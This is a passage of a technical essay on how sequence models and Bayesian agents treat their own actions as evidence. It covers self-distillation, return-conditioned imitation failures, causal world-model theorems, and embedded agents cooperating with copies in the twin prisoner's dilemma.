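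Developers of language models now use a similar method, on-policy self-distillation, and have run into this problem. The same model serves as both "student" and "teacher". The student sees only a problem, while the teacher also sees extra information, such as a reference solution, and evaluates the student's attempts step by step. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites work in which this training made reasoning models less likely to check and correct themselves. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, attributes the harm to the kind of information the teacher receives, since a teacher that already has the answer stops hesitating. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), teachers whose only extra information was the final answer lowered students' average scores by 3.7 points in training with short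 responses and by 5.0 points with longer ones.

*PAST* (2026) proves with a simple example that a perfect teacher can teach a student nothing. The student must write a string of identical bits but begins by choosing each bit at random. The teacher sees the student's finished attempt and repeats its last bit at every position, so the teacher always succeeds. The last bit is unrelated to the earlier ones, so the student's best prediction of the teacher is still 50–50 at every position, and training changes nothing. With ten bits, the student succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. It could succeed every time by copying its own first bit, and a learner rewarded for success could discover this.

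### Evidence from current language models

The 2021 examples were small calculations, not tests of language models. Ortega and colleagues expected the effect to be minor when the conversation contains most of what a human writer would have known, and serious when it contains little and the model can't get more information. They also warned that training a model on its own text would confirm its errors.

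*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports behaviour that resembles self-delusion. Language models given short histories of past moves and rewards tended to repeat the most frequent action, even when the history showed that another action earned more reward. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency in a model with 2 billion parameters but did not remove it. The repetition may have a different cause from that in the five-armed bandit, where the model mistook its own choices for an expert's. A general habit of copying whatever is common in the text would produce the same pattern.

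A model's past mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found this effect in models that looked up numbers and kept a running total over a long series of simple steps. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were affected too, but the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Asking models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Removing older turns from the history helped, because the model then saw fewer of its past errors. Errors may compound because people who have made several mistakes in a text are likely to make more, so a model trained to continue human text treats its own mistakes as evidence of a careless writer.

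A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can distinguish them from words from other sources. Ortega and colleagues recommend thinking of a word the model generates and the same word from another source as two different symbols. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained further after initial text prediction are more certain about what comes next when they read their own text than when they read another model's. This held for every pair of the five models, while a base model without that training showed almost no difference. Current models therefore seem to recognise their own output, at least implicitly. But this doesn't show that they discount it as evidence about the world, and their greater certainty could even be a sign that they count it as evidence.

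### Copying lucky choices

Developers can also get actions from a sequence model by conditioning it on a high reward. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns to predict an action from the current situation and the total reward that followed. The user enters a high reward as the target and carries out the action the model predicts. Ortega and colleagues object that choosing a target is itself an action. If the model conditions on the target, it treats that choice as evidence about the hidden facts that made such a reward possible.

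Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) explain in *You Can't Count on Luck* how this goes wrong when rewards depend on chance. In their gambling example, the record contains equal numbers of rounds for three actions. The safe action always returns 1. One gamble returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The other gamble never returns exactly 1. With 100 rounds of each, 150 rounds returned 1, and 50 of those were lucky gambles. A model with a target of 1 imitates these 150 rounds, so it gambles a third of the time and earns on average

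2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data would not help, because the proportion of lucky gambles would stay the same. In the experiments, the model averaged −0.02 on this task, while the paper's method, ESPER, scored 1.0, the best possible score. ESPER also did better in Connect Four (0.99 against 0.80) and the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 against 0.57).

ESPER sorts the recorded games into groups so that knowing a game's group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond to an action. It then replaces each game's reward with the average for its group. In the gambling example, the rounds could form one group per action, so the lucky gambles would count as −2.5 instead of 1. Paster and colleagues also prove that a model trained to imitate can reliably reach a target only if conditioning on that target leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged.

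The choice of target can matter a lot in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the record contains equal numbers of one-boxing and two-boxing rounds.

| Target | Share of rounds with this result | Action in those rounds | Average earnings from copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | 0.5% | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 49.5% | One box | $990,000 |

A model whose target is the highest recorded amount, $1,001,000, takes both boxes, because only two-boxers whom the predictor misjudged ever received that much. If the record instead listed the average amount for each action, the highest target would be $990,000, and the model would take one box.

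This weakness doesn't depend on the size or age of the model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), conditioning on a high return favours actions with a good best case over actions with a good average, and it gives the optimal policy only when outcomes involve almost no chance or the target return matches what an optimal policy would achieve.

Imitation can also make a good action look bad. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) considers records in which a few players follow an excellent policy and many more follow a poor one. A bold opening might win if the player continued well, but most players who tried it blundered later. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that the opening usually leads to defeat, and so avoids it. Wyeth's swimmer stays on the island for much the same reason.

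### Adapting to a changed environment

An agent with the right causal model could avoid these errors. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether an agent that copes well with change must have learned such a model. Their agent makes one decision in an environment with a fixed causal structure. Someone alters the environment, for example by setting a variable to a particular value or adding noise to it, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent then has to choose well without further practice.

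They prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every change of this kind, then in almost all such tasks its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its payoff. If it only comes within δ of the best expected payoff, its choices determine an approximate model, whose errors are roughly proportional to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct model can choose well after such changes.

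The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent wins 1 if it correctly guesses whether a hidden lamp is on. An observer wants to know r, the probability that the lamp lights when someone presses a switch. The observer tells the agent that someone will press the switch with probability q and otherwise force the lamp off. The lamp is then on with probability q × r, so an optimal agent guesses "on" only if q × r is above 1/2. If its guess changes when q reaches 0.625, r must be 0.8. Repeating the test with the switch forced off shows whether the switch affects the lamp. The observer can then test whatever influences the switch in the same way.

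The agent could be a neural network that maps each announced change to a choice, without containing a causal graph or receiving one from its designer. But an agent that adapts this widely must have acquired the information in a causal model, and its training data may not provide it. In Richens and Everitt's example, a learner knows how often each combination of two variables occurs. Without further assumptions, it can't tell from this which variable causes the other, so no learner with only this information could guarantee good choices after every change. The theorem does not apply to an agent that always plays the same game. AIXI can learn to take one box in the repeated game without knowing why the content matches its choice. The reason would matter if, for example, someone told it that a coin toss would now determine the content.

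Newcomb's problem does not meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and Everitt assume that the decision has no effect on the other variables that influence the payoff, which rules out most reinforcement learning. They expected that this assumption could be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version for agents whose actions affect their surroundings, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. But the predictor's forecast is not an effect of the action. Richens and Everitt use causal evaluation, calculating a policy's value by intervening on the decision.

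They also assume that the best choice depends on the state of the environment. In Newcomb's problem, the dominance argument favours two-boxing in every state. An agent that is optimal by their standard will take both boxes however someone alters the predictor or the content, so we can't learn anything about either from its choices. The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the decision itself, such as forcing the agent to take one box to see whether the content depends on the act or on the disposition behind it.

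One could redraw the problem so that the decision is the choice of a policy. If the predictor reads the policy after the agent adopts it, the forecast and the content of the box become ordinary effects of the decision, and the version by Ceriscioli and Mohan might apply. The agent would then have to adapt to changes in the predictor. For example, if someone reversed every forecast, the agent should switch to taking both boxes. But redrawing the problem this way requires already knowing that the environment responds to the policy, which the learner was supposed to find out.

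## Embedded Bayesian agents in the twin prisoner's dilemma

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice matches the box because someone forecast it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is a copy of the agent, so the two choices match without a forecast. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing what the other does. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
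| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting yields 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 1 more if the other player defects, so causal evaluation favours defection. But two copies that run the same deterministic program on the same inputs always make the same choice, so each gets 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that can learn to cooperate in this game without being told that they face a copy. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that generates the agent's own actions as well as its percepts, and that may contain similar agents. The agent's action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents will do. Joint AIXI has hypotheses of the same form, but it fails to learn on some histories, and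 its hypotheses do not include its own behaviour. To avoid leaving the agent's behaviour out, Meulemans and colleagues draw on two earlier ideas, an agent that learns to predict its own policy and an oracle that lets agents reason about each other.

### An agent that predicts its own policy

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a separate mixture of policies, which it uses to predict its own later actions. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then behave as predicted, whereas AIXI plans all its later actions.

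This method looks only one step ahead, but the policy mixture learns from the agent's record that the agent keeps improving on its predicted behaviour. Once the agent predicts a one-step improvement in its next action, improving on that prediction amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan similarly, because they make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

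Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI. They assumed that the policy mixture can learn the agent's actual policy, and that the agent's predicted behaviour is not much further from optimal after an unusual action than after a typical one. They conjectured that the second assumption holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, but Meulemans and colleagues found a counterexample. For one computable environment and one choice of programming language, an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead never converges to the optimal policy, even though its prior includes the truth. Increasing the number of steps over time avoids the problem.

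*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also finds the assumptions behind the original proof unjustified and proposes a different remedy, which is to make Self-AIXI occasionally pick an action at random. The paper proves without those assumptions that the modified agent's long-run performance comes within a small margin of the best achievable.

Self-AIXI has two mixtures, and evidence that updates one doesn't update the other, so if it cooperates, it learns about itself but not about its twin. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* remarks that one way of defining the value of an action makes Self-AIXI a one-step causal decision theorist instead of an evidential one. The embedded agent has a single mixture of universes, and both actions and percepts change its weights.

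### Hypotheses that include the agent itself

An agent can learn that the other player runs the same program only if it has a hypothesis in which this is true. AIXI has no such hypothesis, because its own actions are harder to compute than any environment it considers. The usual guarantee that its forecasts will become accurate therefore does not apply when the environment contains a second AIXI.

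Adding the missing hypothesis does not solve the problem. Suppose each of two agents has a list of policies that the other might follow, and the first agent's best policy is not on the second agent's list. If the second agent adds it, its own best policy may change to one that the first agent's list lacks. Adding that policy may then change the first agent's best policy. The "grain-of-truth problem" is to find a large set of hypotheses that already contains the policies of the agents who reason with it.

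Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, solve this problem. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may consult the same oracle. Two agents can therefore use the oracle to predict each other.

A program could query the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above 50%, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer is wrong, because always answering yes makes the program always output 0 and always answering no makes it always output 1. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, which is 50% here. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 50% and the random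 answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that answers all such questions consistently.

Meulemans and colleagues use programs with access to a reflective oracle as the agent's hypotheses. They prove that such a program can carry out the embedded agent's policy. Several of these agents and an environment that also runs on such a program together form a universe that is among the hypotheses, so each agent's prior has a grain of truth.

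They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle answers questions about the agents' own forecasts. This inductor stays closer to Solomonoff's method because programs that never produce an output contribute nothing to the forecast, whereas a reflective oracle may assign their missing probability arbitrarily. However, it requires all the agents to have the same prior and lets them look only a limited number of steps ahead.

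No computer can run either kind of oracle. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the agents a consistency worked out in advance. They expect that practical approximations, such as neural networks, will probably lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the theory would still hold.

### How likely a copy has to be

Suppose the agent assigns probability s to the other player running the same program. If the programs differ, the agent expects the other player to cooperate half the time.

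If the agent cooperates, a copy cooperates too and the agent gets 3. Against an unrelated player it gets 3 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. The expected payoff is

3s + 1.5(1 − s) = 1.5 + 1.5s.

If the agent defects, a copy defects too and the agent gets 1. Against an unrelated player it gets 5 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 3. The expected payoff is

s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s.

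Evidential evaluation favours cooperation if 1.5 + 1.5s > 3 − 2s, which simplifies to s > 3/7. The agent should therefore cooperate if it thinks its opponent is more than about 43% likely to be a copy. At s = 0.6, for example, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8.

This calculation assumes that the agent's action does not change s. If cooperating made a copy seem more likely, or defecting made one seem less likely, each formula would need its own value of s.

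The threshold also depends on what the agent expects from unrelated players. It is 1/3 if they always defect and 1/2 if they always cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Defecting then gains 1 against an unrelated player, whatever that player does, and loses 1 against a copy, so the threshold is 1/2 in either case.

### Learning that the other player is a copy

In the main example, two identical agents play the game repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither has any reason to build a reputation. Each agent starts with a list of deterministic policies, weighted by how likely each seems, and gives probability α to the hypothesis that both players have the same policy from this list and 1 − α to the hypothesis that each player's policy was drawn from it independently.

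Since the agents have the same program and the same history, they always choose alike. Let m be the total weight of the policies that would have produced one player's actions so far. If the players share a policy, the probability of the record is m, because one draw has to fit. If their policies are independent, it is m², because two draws have to fit. The odds that the other player is a copy are therefore

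α / ((1 − α) × m).

These odds grow as the record rules out more policies. The agent's next action doesn't change them, because it is equally likely under both hypotheses.

As an invented example, suppose α is 20%, policies that defect for as long as the other player defects have 10% of the weight on the list, and each round of mutual defection rules out half of the rest.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Weight m of the policies that fit | Probability s of a copy |
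|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 55% | 31% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 43% |
| 3 | 21.25% | 54% |

With the payoffs of Meulemans and colleagues, both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate after that. But if α were 5%, they would defect forever, even though they are copies. The probability of a copy could never rise above about 34% during mutual defection, because the weight of the policies that fit can't fall below 10%. In this example, the agents eventually cooperate only if α is above 1/11, or about 9%.

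The agents' prior therefore affects what happens as well as what they believe. Agents with α = 20% end up cooperating with each other, while those with α = 5% end up defecting, and both groups correctly predict what they will see. Meulemans and colleagues describe embedded agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

The agent loses little reward in finding out that the other player is not a copy. Suppose it cooperates in the fourth round against an unrelated player that always defects. It gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting. The mismatch between the two players' actions rules out the hypothesis that they share a policy, so the agent defects from then on.

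### Why simpler universes contain more copies

The result depends on α, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses justifies setting it high. A program for a universe with two copies of the agent needs to describe the agent only once. If the description takes 1,000 bits and the instruction to use it twice takes 20, the program takes 1,020 bits. A program for a universe with two unrelated agents of the same complexity takes about 2,000. Under a Solomonoff prior, the universe with copies therefore has about 2^980 times the weight.

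They also expect similar agents to be common outside thought experiments. Developers build many AI agents from the same base model, and related organisms share genes. Agents with different origins may still solve the same problem in the same way.

They define the "degree of structural similarity" between a policy and an environment as the logarithm of the ratio of the pair's weight in the prior to the product of their separate weights. This measures how strongly the prior links the two. They prove that, under a Solomonoff prior, some pairs have an arbitrarily high degree of similarity, whichever programming language defines the prior. They also prove that an agent that takes such links into account predicts at least as well as one that ignores them, on average over the universes in its prior.

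This doesn't guarantee that s is above 3/7 in a particular game. The factor of 2^980 comes from comparing a copy with one specific unrelated agent, but the agent has to compare a copy with everything else the other player might be. A program that always defects might take only ten bits. A universe with the agent and this program would take about 1,010 bits and have about 1,000 times the weight of the universe with two copies. A long record of mutual defection would not change this ratio, because both universes predict it.

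A more complicated record of matching choices would be stronger evidence that the players are copies. If two players had made the same 100 unpredictable choices, describing a universe with an unrelated player would take about 100 extra bits to reproduce the matching choices. Describing a universe with copies would take no extra bits, so it would soon be the better explanation. But copies that defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma produce no such record, so the number of bits needed to specify a copy may matter more than the complexity of the agent.

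### Subjective and objective equilibria

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define two related concepts for embedded agents.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs when it treats its actions as evidence. Those beliefs must also assign every possible history its actual probability under the agents' policies. In an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, the believed and actual probabilities of any event may differ by up to ε.

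Mutual cooperation can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, but only if the agent has the right beliefs about what its twin will do if it defects. An agent that is certain it will cooperate gives defection a probability of zero, so it cannot condition on defecting. Meulemans and colleagues therefore treat certainty as the limit of a series of less certain beliefs. For example, the agent might first give mutual cooperation a probability of 99% and mutual defection 1%, then 99.9% and 0.1%, and so on. At every stage it expects its twin to defect if it does, so it expects a payoff of 1 from defecting and 3 from cooperating.

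The remaining probability could instead go to the outcome in which the agent defects and its twin cooperates. Defecting would then be worth 5 at every stage. Both series end in certainty that the players will cooperate, and both fit a record of only cooperation, but cooperation is the better choice only under the first.

An embedded equilibrium is the objective counterpart. Each policy must be the best one given what the other players actually do and what they would do if the agent took an action its policy never takes. A "dependency distribution" specifies the second part and comes from outside the agents, for example from a developer who makes all the players use the same parameters. With shared parameters, a player could defect only if the others defected too, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If the distribution instead keeps the other players' policies fixed, the concept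 reduces to a Nash equilibrium, and mutual cooperation does not qualify. The concept is less neutral than its name suggests because someone has to choose the distribution, and causal and evidential theorists would choose differently.

The main convergence theorem covers games that repeat forever, in which the agents see all past actions and know their own payoffs. It has three conditions:

- Each agent gives every finite history a positive probability.
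- Each agent's prior has a grain of truth.
- Each agent follows the best policy according to its beliefs.

Then, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium for the rest of the game. If all the agents also have the same mixture of universes, their behaviour comes within ε of that in some ε-embedded equilibrium.

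The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. In the example, mutual cooperation with α = 20% and mutual defection with α = 5% both satisfy it. The result is even weaker when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies can then form a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs about the actions the agents never take.

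### What uniform play leaves open

Suppose the agent and another player have cooperated for 1,000 rounds, with the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two explanations fit the record:

| The other player | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent's program | 3 | 1 |
| Is unrelated and always cooperates | 3 | 5 |

Both explanations predict the same result if the agent cooperates again, so another cooperative round will not change their odds. If these are the only two possibilities, defecting has an expected payoff of 5 − 4s, and the agent cooperates if s is above 1/2. The value of s comes from the prior and from earlier rounds that ruled out other policies. If the other player is unrelated, the agent could be giving up a payoff of 2 in every round without finding out.

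The agent could learn whether its opponent is a copy or an unconditional cooperator by deliberately defecting once. If its program prescribes defection in round 1,001, a copy will defect too and the agent will get 1, but it will get 5 against an unconditional cooperator. An agent that cares only about the current round has no reason to defect just to gain this information. A more patient agent would weigh the odds against the number of rounds left, as AIXI does with an action it has not tried.

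Meulemans and colleagues recognise that embedded agents may explore too little. Like AIXI with a dogmatic prior, an agent may expect disaster if it departs from its policy. They add that treating actions as evidence can make this worse, because the agent may take the departure itself as a sign that its universe has low rewards. They suggest adapting methods such as Thompson sampling, but warn that random exploration can lead an agent to disable itself.

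Random exploration may also measure a different payoff from that of a reasoned choice. Suppose two copies each use a private coin to decide when to explore. When the agent's coin makes it defect, its twin usually cooperates, so the agent gets 5. This is the correct payoff for defecting because of a coin toss, but not for defecting as a result of reasoning that the twin shares. If the copies used the same random numbers, they would defect together and each get 1. The same test can therefore favour either action, depending on whether the copies share their random numbers.

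If Q-learners with private randomness kept exploring and settled on a policy in the twin prisoner's dilemma, they would settle on defection, the only ratifiable policy. The demonstration with the language model Kimi K2.6 suggests a similar conclusion.

### Cooperation without an embedded agent

An agent can cooperate with its twin without regarding itself as part of the universe. It sees the twin's move only after making its own, just as it sees the content of an opaque box only after choosing. An environment program can therefore copy the agent's action and present it as the twin's move. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with ordinary environment hypotheses learns to cooperate if it gives this program enough weight. The required weight equals the embedded agent's threshold for α.

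AIXI's hypotheses include this short copying program. None of them contains another AIXI, but AIXI doesn't need one that does if the twins always choose alike, because the copying program predicts every round correctly. Whether AIXI cooperates then depends on its prior, as it does for the embedded agent.

Meulemans and colleagues object that this agent wrongly believes its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. They also think a high weight is harder to justify for an environment that copies the agent's action than for a universe with two identical agents. In the repeated game, however, the history of play fits both beliefs equally well.

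The two beliefs can lead to different forecasts in a new game. Suppose one twin is a buyer and the other a seller, with different actions available to each. The rule that the other player copies the agent's action no longer makes sense, but an agent that believes it faces a copy of itself can still predict the other player by considering what it would do in that role. Meulemans and colleagues regard this kind of prediction as one of the main advantages of embedded agents, since it applies to situations neither player has met before.

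### The causal objection

Meulemans and colleagues accept causal evaluation for an agent that is separate from the system it models, because its action comes from outside that system and an intervention describes it correctly. But an embedded agent's deliberation is part of how the universe unfolds. They argue that treating its choice as an intervention discards evidence about similar agents, which can lead to worse predictions and results.

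A causal decision theorist can agree that the agent is part of the universe and still recommend defection because it dominates cooperation, as the philosopher David Lewis did in 1979.

The claim that a causal agent makes worse predictions is also weaker than it sounds, because the agent can use its similarity to its twin to predict what the twin will do. If it knows that it faces a copy and that it is going to defect, it can correctly infer that the copy will defect too. It disagrees with the evidential agent only about what would happen if it cooperated, which it never does.

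Two evidential agents that know they are copies get 3 each, while two causal agents get 1 each. The causal theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the game rewards irrationality. But a developer choosing one program for both players faces a different decision. Installing a cooperative program causes both players to cooperate, so the developer should install it even by causal reasoning.

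Functional decision theory, another rival to causal decision theory, extends this reasoning to the agent itself. The agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its program wherever that program runs. But a deterministic program has only one output for a given input, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of what would follow if it had another. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent is uncertain which program it runs. It can condition on either cooperating or defecting as long as its prior includes programs that do each.
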